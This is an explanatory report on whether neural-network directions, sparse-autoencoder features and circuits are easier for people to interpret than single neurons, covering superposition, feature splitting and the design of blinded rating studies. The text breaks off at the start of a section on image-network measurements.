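# Whether directions and circuits in neural networks are easier to understand than single neurons, and what blinded human judgements show

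## Neurons, directions and circuits: what is being compared

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by breaking the network into pieces that a person can understand one at a time. The most obvious piece is the neuron, a single unit that outputs one number. Researchers also study directions, which are patterns across many neurons, and circuits, which are small groups of neurons or directions together with the connections between them.

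Researchers' views on which unit to study have shifted. In *Zoom In* (2020), an essay that introduced much of the field's vocabulary, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues took directions as their basic unit but often found it most helpful to talk about individual neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, including Olah, wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". That claim is about people as much as about networks, so it can be tested with human judgements.

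### From neuron to direction

A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will respond to. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its output is well away from zero, and *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) also uses the term this way.

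The word "neuron" means slightly different things in different networks. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In this report, a transformer's neurons are the units in the hidden layer of each MLP block. The block processes every token separately, so each neuron gives one number per token. In a convolutional image network, a unit applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so it produces a grid of numbers. Researchers usually reduce this grid to one number by taking the mean or the maximum.

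A layer's activation vector is the list of its neurons' outputs for one input. The small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons in its MLP layer, so the layer's activation vector for each token is 512 numbers, or a point in a space with 512 axes.

A direction in that space is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, with a fixed weight for each neuron. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and a picture of a cat produces the activation vector (2, 1) while a picture of a car produces (1, 2). Both neurons fire for both pictures, so neither detects only cats or only cars. If the first neuron has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of −1, the cat scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 and the car scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. With the weights swapped, the car scores 3 and the cat 0. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron.

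Bricken and colleagues use the same geometry in reverse. They write the activation vector x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction, and each f is how strongly that direction is active for a given input. In the toy layer (with b at zero, and ignoring the convention that every d has length 1), the cat's direction is (2, 1) and the car's is (1, 2). A picture containing both a cat and a car, each with strength 1, would give (3, 3). The weights that read the cat out of the layer, 2 and −1, differ from the direction that stores it. From here on, a feature is a direction that a learning method such as a sparse autoencoder has found, whether or not anyone can name it. There may be more features than neurons, which researchers call superposition.

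A layer has infinitely many directions and a limited number of neurons, and the usual reason for expecting the neurons to stand out is the nonlinearity. ReLU acts on each neuron's sum separately, which distinguishes the neurons' axes from all other sets of axes in the same space. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, mention this as the common informal explanation of why any neurons make sense at all. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual property, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve.

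### Neurons with several meanings

Real networks fall short of that ideal. Inception v1, an image classifier from Google, contains a neuron labelled 4e:55 that fires for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some property, such as roundness, using feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image until it makes the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The technique produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element that would explain all of them.

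Similarly, one neuron in the language model with 512 neurons fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the text a browser sends to a server to get a page) and Korean text. Neurons like these are called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to one concept is called monosemantic.

The distinction depends on what a person regards as unrelated. Cats and cars are clearly unrelated, but Inception v1 also has a neuron that fires for dog heads facing either left or right, with a separate pathway for each, and Olah and colleagues count that as one concept in two versions. Many cases fall between these two, and no formula settles them, so the evidence on this subject has to rely on human judgement.

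### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of units, and the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour of the model. Olah and colleagues define the nodes as neurons or directions and the edges as the network's own weights. One of their examples is a car detector in a middle layer of Inception v1, which takes input from earlier units that respond to wheels and to windows. It fires when windows are at the top of its field of view and wheels are at the bottom. A researcher can read this rule off the weights, then check it by predicting the effect of editing a weight and making the edit.

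Polysemantic neurons make the weights between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. In the layer after the car detector, for example, the network spreads information about cars across several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. If a researcher used directions as nodes instead, a single line could connect "car" in one layer to "car" in the next. But the network doesn't store the strength of that connection as one number, so the researcher has to calculate it from all the weights between the neurons that the two directions combine.

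### The precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists debated whether single neurons or populations are the better unit for understanding the brain before AI researchers had a similar debate about neural networks. The single-neuron doctrine, as Klindt and colleagues describe it, holds that individual sensory neurons encode individually meaningful properties. From the 1950s onwards, recordings of cells that fired for particular spots and lines seemed to support it. Its best-known example is a cell in a human patient that, according to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and landmarks. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the cell also fired for a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*,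 which suggests that it represented something broader than one person. The rival idea is the population code, in which the joint activity of many cells carries the information. It gained support as electrodes came to record hundreds or thousands of cells at once, and as researchers found that many cells in higher brain areas have mixed selectivity, meaning that their firing depends on several variables in combination. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience*, judged that the newer doctrine was "drawing level" with the older. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, treat the two as complementary levels of analysis. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) draws the parallel with AI and applies a caution from neuroscience, that an experimenter may be able to decode information from a population of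 cells that makes no use of it.

### What "interpretable" can mean

That caution applies to the word "interpretable" as well, which researchers use for at least three different properties.

In the loosest sense, a unit is interpretable if a person who sees examples of what activates it feels able to explain it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an interpretation is to people. Rating studies mostly measure plausibility, though a careful scoring scheme can also make raters check the explanation against further examples.

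A stricter sense requires the person to predict when the unit will fire. In the forced-choice task that Klindt and colleagues describe, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least, then picks which of two new images also activates it strongly. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Each choice is either right or wrong, so a vague sense of understanding is not enough. But a participant can succeed by matching colours or textures, without having a concept they could put into words. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) sets a comparable standard for written explanations, under which a good explanation lets a reader tell which inputs will activate the unit strongly and which will not.

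The third sense concerns what a unit does in the model. Someone who can predict perfectly when a unit fires may still not know how it affects later layers, or whether they use it at all. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term faithfulness for how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's actual reasoning. Researchers test this by setting the unit's output to zero, or forcing it high, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) evaluates explanations in two separate modes, one that checks them against inputs and another that checks for causal effects.

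An explanation can meet one standard and fail another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concerns systems that turn a model's activations into a written description and then rebuild the activations from the text. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" may be highly plausible and still unfaithful. The system could also successfully rebuild the activations from a description in a code that no human can read. Bricken and colleagues therefore ask that people be able to interpret both when each feature in a set is active and what effects it has downstream, that the two interpretations agree, and that the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does.

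### Blinding, random samples and weak activations

People readily find patterns, even where there are none. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an early language model from Google. (Their neurons are the 768 numbers that the model's last layer produces to summarise a sentence, not MLP units.) The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia passages that did so were about historical events, or perhaps just began with a date. In novels, they were sentences in which somebody pulls out a document or a business card. A researcher who had looked only at the Quora questions would have been confident in a wrong explanation.

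As a baseline, Bolukbasi and colleagues included sets of ten randomly chosen sentences, and the annotators did not know which sets these were. Both annotators still found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets (14%), and only one of them did in another 38%. Without such a baseline, nobody can tell how many of the patterns raters report are real.

Studies blind raters because a rater who knows that an item comes from the new method may look harder for a pattern in it, or forgive more exceptions, even without being dishonest. The risk is greatest when the rater helped to invent the method, which is common. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, the blinded annotator was one of the paper's authors. Blinding is imperfect, since neurons and features may produce examples so different that an experienced rater can guess which is which.

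The choice of units matters as much, because a few clear features or neurons show that clear ones exist but not how common they are. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked the features they analyse in most detail, including one for Arabic script, because these were easier to study. To learn about the typical unit, researchers have to sample neurons and features at random and report on all those sampled, including any the rater can't make sense of.

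The comparison also depends on which examples are chosen for each unit. The quickest way to get a sense of what a neuron does is to look at the inputs that activate it most, and for years this was standard practice. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this misses. They switched off the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and recorded the effect on the classifier's accuracy and error for each of 50,000 images. The 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for an average of about 0.26% of its total effect, well above their proportional share of 0.03%. Even the top tenth of the images accounted for only 31%.

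A neuron's weaker activations can also come from different kinds of input than its strongest ones. Neuron 136 in a late layer of ResNet-50 fires most strongly for snow and skiing, and more weakly for dog-like animals. Anyone who saw only its top examples would call it monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues thought their earlier work had this weakness, so they divided the activation range, from zero to the unit's maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. Strong activations are rarer than weak ones, but they tend to affect the output more, so errors about them matter more. Sampling from equal intervals is a compromise that gives strong activations more weight than their frequency alone would justify.

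Raters also need to see inputs on which the unit does not fire. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a neuron fires only for the first three. A rater who sees only those three has no reason to prefer the correct explanation, "pet", to "animal", because both fit. The other three pictures rule out "animal" because they show animals for which the neuron does not fire.

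### Three comparisons

"Are directions easier to understand than neurons?" is too loose a question to answer. Neurons are themselves directions, and most of the others are ones that nobody would ever have a reason to look at. The studies compare more specific things:

- Any direction against neurons. Researchers draw directions at random and ask whether people find them as clear as neurons. If people do, the neurons' axes have no special claim on our attention. If neurons come out ahead, that is evidence for a privileged basis.
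- Learned features against neurons. The directions here come from a method that searches for good ones. They could easily beat neurons even if random directions lose to them. The learned set may also be much larger than the layer: Bricken and colleagues concentrate on a set of 4,096 features for 512 neurons. Each feature can then cover less ground than a neuron, which may in itself make it easier to explain.
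- Circuits of features against circuits of neurons. Researchers take one behaviour of the model and look for a small set of features, and a small set of neurons, that accounts for it. They can then compare the size of the two circuits and how well each reproduces the behaviour. Whether a person can follow the result is a further matter, since a circuit of several hundred clear features may be harder to grasp than one of ten rather murky neurons.

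## Why a network may spread concepts across neurons, and how the directions are recovered

The usual explanation for neurons with several unrelated meanings is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so training gives each concept its own direction and lets the directions overlap. Each neuron then helps represent several concepts and fires for all of them. If this is right, the separate meanings are still present in the layer, and researchers can recover them if they can find the directions.

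The hypothesis assumes that networks store concepts as directions. Elhage and colleagues think this is likely because a neuron first takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which lets it read a direction in a single step. Most other encodings would take several layers to read.

This hypothesis has survived one serious test. Researchers had trained a transformer on the moves of the board game Othello. A nonlinear probe could tell from its activations whether a given square was black, white or empty, but a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict some property) could not. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda describes how he got linear probes to work by fitting them to predict whether a square held the current player's colour or the opponent's. When he edited the activations along those directions, the model played moves that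 were legal on the edited board. The earlier linear probe had failed because of a poor choice of concept. The possibility of such mistakes also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a critic can never be sure of having tried the right concepts.

### Three concepts in two neurons

A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to each other. But Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. If a network uses these directions to represent concepts, the concepts interfere with each other, so when one is active, the readings for the others change slightly too. To test whether training would produce such directions despite the interference, they built a toy model small enough to understand completely.

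The input x is a list of numbers, one for each concept. (Elhage and colleagues call these features.) Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list into a smaller number of neurons, h = Wx, and the same matrix turned on its side expands it again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one concept, and each entry of WᵀW outside the diagonal measures how much two of those directions overlap. The constant b can cancel small amounts of interference. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all the concepts, where the importance Iᵢ sets how heavily an error on concept i counts.

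Suppose there are three concepts and two neurons. The three directions can point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of them overlap by −0.5. With b at zero, the model's output depends on how many concepts are active at once:

| Active concepts | WᵀWx | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
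| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a concept perfectly when it appears alone, because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two concepts appear together, the network recovers each at half strength, and when three appear together, they cancel out.

Interference matters more when concepts are often active together, because it occurs when an input contains more than one. If three concepts are each active on 5% of inputs, independently of one another, about 14% of inputs contain at least one concept, and only 5% of those inputs have interference. If each concept is active on half of inputs, 57% of the inputs with at least one concept have interference.

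The alternative is to give two of the concepts a neuron each and drop the third, always guessing its average value. If concepts are either on (1) or off (0) and equally important, dropping one gives an average squared error of 0.0475 per input at 5% activity, compared with 0.0039 for the triangle. At 50% activity, the triangle is worse, at 0.56 against 0.25. The triangle has the lower error when each concept is active less than a third of the time. That threshold falls to about 8% if the third concept is only a tenth as important as the others.

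The neurons of the triangle model are puzzling when examined one at a time, because neither stands for a single concept. The first outputs 1 for concept 1 and −0.5 for either of the others. The second outputs 0 for concept 1, 0.87 for concept 2 and −0.87 for concept 3. All three concepts can still be read from the two outputs together.

### What training does in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues found that a model can learn on its own to store more concepts than it has neurons. They trained a model with two neurons on five concepts of varying importance. When every concept was always active, the model stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Without the ReLU on the output, the model never stored more concepts than it had neurons, however sparse the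 data.

The switch from one arrangement to another is abrupt. In the smallest version, with two concepts and one neuron, Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the importance of the second concept and trained ten models at each setting. The second concept was either missing, had the neuron to itself, or shared it with the first by pointing in the opposite direction. A calculation of the best possible loss predicted sharp boundaries between these outcomes, and the trained models showed the same boundaries.

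A larger version had 400 equally important concepts and 30 neurons. They measured what fraction of a dimension each concept took up. The fractions clustered at values that match regular shapes: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles like the one above, 3/4 for tetrahedra, and 2/5 for pentagons. They suspect this geometry is at least partly a quirk of the toy model, since real concepts differ in importance and frequency and tend to occur together.

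Where possible, training put the directions of concepts that tend to occur together at right angles, and it let the directions of concepts that never occur together overlap. Two concepts that are never active at once can't corrupt each other's readings. Bricken and colleagues later saw something similar in their small language model, where one neuron fired for a mixture of languages other than English. A passage is rarely in two languages, so languages can share a neuron with little interference.

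A layer can hold only a limited number of concepts. Exponentially many directions can be nearly at right angles, but the model also has to recover the concepts from them. Elhage and colleagues show that the number of concepts can grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, using results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The proportion rises steeply as concepts get rarer. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same toy model with all concepts equally important and finds that some may still go unrepresented. It distinguishes partial representation, in which directions overlap and some concepts are still missing, from full representation, in which every concept has a direction.

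Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results, according to their comments on the paper, so there is little doubt that superposition happens in these models. The Redwood group also found that the boundaries between arrangements looked quite different with other nonlinear functions. Whether superposition happens in large networks has to be inferred, and the best argument is that real concepts are sparse enough to make it worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about people of modest public profile, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one such person would be idle almost all the time.

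### Why neurons still have some claim to meaning

In the models described so far, the neurons have no special status. Replacing W with OW, where O is a rotation, rotates the hidden layer but leaves the output unchanged, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. The triangle can therefore sit at any angle, and what each neuron responds to depends on the angle training produces. The same is true of parts of real networks such as the residual stream, the running total that carries information from one layer of a transformer to the next. Elhage and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask whether one axis of such a space is interpretable.

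A nonlinear function on the hidden layer changes this. A ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The rotated network therefore computes something different, which makes the neurons' axes a privileged basis.

This favours aligning concepts with neurons, at least when the network has to do something nonlinear with each concept. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to output the absolute value of every input. A ReLU network can do this with two neurons per concept, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a model with three concepts and six neurons learned this solution. In a model with 100 concepts and only 40 neurons, each neuron represented a single concept when the concepts were dense, but the neurons became polysemantic when the concepts were sparse enough, and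 the model still computed useful approximations.

In between, Elhage and colleagues found both kinds of neuron in the same model, and the most important concepts tended to have their own neurons. Many of the other neurons had a large weight for one concept and small weights for one or more others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main concept, and its weaker ones from a mixture. The ResNet-50 neuron that fires strongly for snow and weakly for dogs shows the same pattern.

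Klindt and colleagues offer a geometric reason why some neurons are clearer than others. For any given input, a ReLU layer sets many neurons to zero. When only one stays positive, that neuron carries everything the layer passes on about the input. The researchers therefore expected neurons that tend to fire alone to be easier to interpret. In the image network they studied, neurons that fired along with the rest of the layer did score lower on their automated measure of how similar a neuron's most activating images are to one another.

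A privileged basis therefore encourages a network to align concepts with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Sparsity and a shortage of neurons encourage the network to spread concepts across neurons, and the theory doesn't predict how these pressures balance in a given network. But it suggests that the balance may differ between image classifiers and language models, and between layers of the same model, so a result from one may not hold for another.

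### Several meanings without superposition

It is tempting to treat every polysemantic neuron as evidence of superposition, but neurons can acquire several meanings in other ways.

Bricken and colleagues give an example with four concepts, A, B, C and D, that are equally common and never occur together. A different token follows each concept, and a model has to predict that token using one neuron that is either on or off. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token.

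Suppose the neuron fires only for A. When it fires, the model can predict the token with certainty and the loss is zero. In the other three quarters of cases, the model has to split its probability evenly over three tokens and the loss is ln 3, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. Now suppose the neuron fires for both A and B. The model then always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

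Bricken and colleagues came to this example after training language models in which only one neuron could fire at a time. This constraint rules out superposition, but to their surprise many of the neurons were still polysemantic. The result persuaded them to stop trying to build models with clean neurons and to decompose finished models instead, though other researchers have since taken the first approach further. The effect depends on the loss function, and under squared error the clean and mixed arrangements can do equally well.

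In this example, the neuron outputs the same number for A as for B, so no direction in that layer can separate them. The layer encodes only "A or B", however odd that combination looks to a person.

A network can also spread concepts across neurons through rotation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a layer may hold no more concepts than it has neurons and still store them along directions that don't line up with the neurons. For example, the previous section's two-neuron layer holds two concepts, cat and car, and both neurons fire for both. Directions are better units than neurons in this case, but there are no concepts to discover beyond the number of neurons. In superposition, a layer has more concepts than neurons, which always implies polysemantic neurons.

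Concepts can also come to share a neuron by chance, even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. The random weights at the start of training can push several concepts toward the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations can keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), as described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), proved this for simplified networks and observed it in trained ones.

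*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that a list of confusing neurons does not establish superposition. To show that a layer holds more concepts than it has neurons, a researcher has to recover that many concepts from it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Recovering the directions is hard because the researcher knows neither what they are nor how active each one is. Even if the directions were known, a vector of 512 numbers could not in general determine the strengths of 4,096 features, since infinitely many combinations would fit. The problem becomes solvable if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at a time, because very few such combinations will fit. Mathematicians call the search for both the directions and the strengths dictionary learning.

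A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates this search. Bricken and colleagues trained one on the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. The SAE processes each activation vector x in two steps.

The encoder estimates how active every feature is:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

It subtracts a constant vector b_d and then computes each feature's strength the way a neuron computes its output. The list f holds these strengths, most of which should be zero.

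The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector with the sum of directions from the previous section, here in matrix form:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. When two features have similar directions, training moves their encoder weights apart, so one is less likely to respond to the other's inputs.

Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small, on average over the data:

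‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding x. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and so pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives sparser features and a worse reconstruction. Every direction is kept at length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by making the directions long and the strengths tiny.

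In the triangle example, an SAE with three features could use the three directions as both its encoder weights and its decoder columns. For an input with one active concept, its feature values would be (1, 0, 0), and it would rebuild the layer's two numbers exactly. But the L1 penalty would pull the active feature below its true value. If x lies exactly one unit along a feature's direction, the loss for a feature value f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this shrinkage and reviews designs that avoid it. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty and keeps only the K strongest features for each input. A gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly, and penalises only the first computation.

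The expansion factor is the number of features divided by the number of neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried factors from 1, which gives 512 features, to 256, which gives 131,072. Their main dictionary has a factor of 8. They trained it on 8 billion activation vectors and found that more training data made the features look sharper.

Some features stop firing during training. To put them back to use, Bricken and colleagues checked at four points in training for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They pointed each one at an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly, and gave it low encoder weights so that it would fire only weakly at first. Other features still fire, but very rarely. In one dictionary, a whole cluster fired on roughly one token in ten million. The researchers could interpret almost none of these features, and they regard the cluster as an artefact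 of training. Including or excluding such features can change how interpretable a study's average feature appears.

The researchers had no single measure of whether an SAE was working. They tried one based on information theory, but it didn't track how interpretable the features seemed. So they used several signs together, including the reconstruction error, how often features fired, and whether the features seemed interpretable on inspection. Human judgement therefore helped to shape the method before anyone rated its output. This is a sensible way to develop a tool, but it gives features an advantage over neurons, which nobody had tuned for readability.

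Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the research company Conjecture provided some independent support by testing an SAE on artificial data with known directions. The SAE recovered directions almost identical to the true ones. Their early attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, as they report in a comment on the toy-model paper. The artificial-data test shows that an SAE can find sparse directions where they exist, but not that a language model has them.

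### How features compare with neurons and other directions

Most of the features that Bricken and colleagues found do not correspond to single neurons. Their Arabic-script feature has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are all negative. When they searched the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron, they found only one example containing Arabic. Someone studying the model one neuron at a time would have had no reason to suspect that it treats Arabic script as a category.

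Neel Nanda repeated the exercise on another one-layer model. About 4% of the features' directions were concentrated in a single neuron, another 4% in two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread over many. But the weights had a higher kurtosis than those of random directions, meaning that unusually large weights were more common, so the neurons' axes were still privileged to some extent. Both forces in the theory seem to affect the directions, with superposition having a much stronger effect.

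None of this guarantees that people will understand the features, because the SAE's loss function has no term for human understanding. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list the usual aims of SAEs: more features than neurons, directions nearly at right angles, and few features active at once. They argue that a dictionary could meet all three conditions and still match no human concept.

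Researchers also have other ways of choosing directions:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions at right angles along which the activations vary most, and can find no more of them than there are neurons.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rebuilds activations by adding up parts, with no negative numbers in either the parts or their strengths.
- K-means sorts activation vectors into clusters and treats the centre of each cluster as a direction.
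- A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output, so its features describe what the block computes.

Even if a researcher finds directions with perfectly clear meanings, some of the connections between them may be meaningless. In the triangle model, WᵀW contains a weight of −0.5 from each concept to each of the others, although the three concepts are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such values interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and see them as a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general, beyond its behaviour on a single example.

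### Feature splitting

A researcher has to choose how many features an SAE may learn, and the choice affects which features appear. Bricken and colleagues noticed this with base64, a code that writes computer data as a string of letters and digits. Their SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They call this feature splitting.

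The three base64 features responded to different things. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The digit feature made another digit less likely to come next, which is correct because the model's vocabulary would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text. Splitting had revealed a real distinction between encoded text and other encoded data, which the researchers had not expected a model with 512 neurons to make.

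Other splits seem less likely to reveal concepts the model uses. One of the large dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics. The L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, may be partly responsible. Suppose the layer stores "the" along one direction and "physics text" along another, at right angles, each with strength 1. An SAE that uses a separate feature for each has a total strength of 2. An SAE with a single feature for "the" in physics, pointing halfway between them, can rebuild the same vector with a strength of only 1.41. If the SAE has features to spare, the combined feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty, whether or not the model itself uses the combination as a unit.

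Bricken and colleagues recognise that the penalty may push too far towards combined features, but think many of them are genuine. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics papers can raise the probability of the particular nouns that follow it there, whereas a model that stored "the" and "physics" separately could only add their effects on the next word.

Splitting can also happen without any meaningful distinction. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports SAEs that divided an attribute with only two values into ten or more features, each covering a small group of examples with nothing obvious in common. To find out why, the researchers made artificial data in which the activation vectors form two round clouds. The natural dictionary has one feature for each cloud, but an SAE with enough suitably random features reached a lower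 loss. Changing the strength of the L1 penalty, λ, would not fix this, even with unlimited data.

Finer features can also leave gaps in broader ones. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Chanin and colleagues (2024) found cases where a feature for words that start with L existed alongside a feature for the token "lion". The general feature could then fail to activate on "lion" because the specific one already covered it. A person who interpreted the general feature as "starts with L" would be nearly right, but couldn't explain the exceptions from that feature alone.

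### Whether there is one true dictionary

Bricken and colleagues suggest that splitting may be harmless. On their account, a model has some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters. A small dictionary finds one feature per cluster, while a large one finds the individual features within each cluster. A dictionary of any size would then give a fair summary of the model.

They also have evidence that features recur across training runs, and do so more reliably than neurons. They trained two copies of their transformer from different random starting weights and found the closest match in the second copy to each feature in the first. The median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

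Later work fits the map picture less well. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tests whether any dictionary could be canonical, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. The researchers trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It broke many of those features into components that resembled the features a smaller SAE finds in the model directly. So the features of a large dictionary are often combinations of those in a small one, as the arithmetic for "the" in physics would suggest. If larger dictionaries are partly made of such combinations, then increasing their size does not lead to a set of basic units.

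*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights, and finds that they learn different features. Earlier studies had found SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty to be stable, so the result depends partly on the SAE's design. The features can still be meaningful, since several different dictionaries may each describe the layer well. But a rating study measures the features of only one dictionary, and a person could understand each of them without knowing which features the model itself uses.

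One possible reason SAEs learn different features is that some concepts don't fit on a single direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* mentions evidence from Engels and colleagues (2024) for features that no set of separate directions can capture, and suggests that different SAEs may approximate these in different ways. On a clock face, for example, twelve is as close to one as it is to eleven, so the natural way to store the hours is around a circle, which takes up two dimensions. An SAE can cover the circle with four, twelve or sixty features, each responding to a stretch of it, and no number of features is the correct one. A bigger dictionary will produce narrower stretches.

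Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. They call such shapes feature manifolds and wonder whether these manifolds explain why features keep splitting as dictionaries grow. Chiaburu and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) argue researchers should analyse whole manifolds instead of individual directions. A person might well find a single manifold for the time of day easier to understand than sixty features that each cover a slice of it, even if raters would score each feature highly.

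## Measurements on image networks: single units, random directions and learned directions

There are theoretical reasons to expect both clear and mixed neurons, so researchers have to measure how common each kind is. They began with image classifiers, where anyone can look at the pictures that activate a unit, but the early results contradicted each other.

### The claim that any direction will do

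Researchers usually study a neuron by looking at the images that activate it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did the same for random directions. They used images held back from training, and printed the top-scoring images for each neuron or direction in a row.

In "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013), Szegedy et al. compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions. In a network that classified handwritten digits, they captioned one neuron's images "sensitive to lower round stroke" and one random direction's images "sensitive to lower left loop". They found the random directions just as easy to caption as the neurons. The images for both also looked coherent in AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. They concluded that random directions were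 "semantically indistinguishable" from neurons, and that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole.

The evidence for this is the printed rows of images, four for neurons and four for random directions in the digit experiment. Szegedy and colleagues report no outside raters, no blinding and no count of how many directions gave a coherent row. Presumably they judged the rows themselves, knowing which were which. They also don't explain how they chose which rows to print.

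Even a meaningless direction should have somewhat coherent top images. There are only ten digits, and a trained network tends to place images of the same digit close together in activation space. Any direction will rank one of these ten groups highest, so its top images will mostly show the same digit. One random direction's row contains only 2s. Readers can easily see what these images have in common, but not what else activates the direction a little less strongly. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis did not explain the network's behaviour on other inputs.

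### Network Dissection

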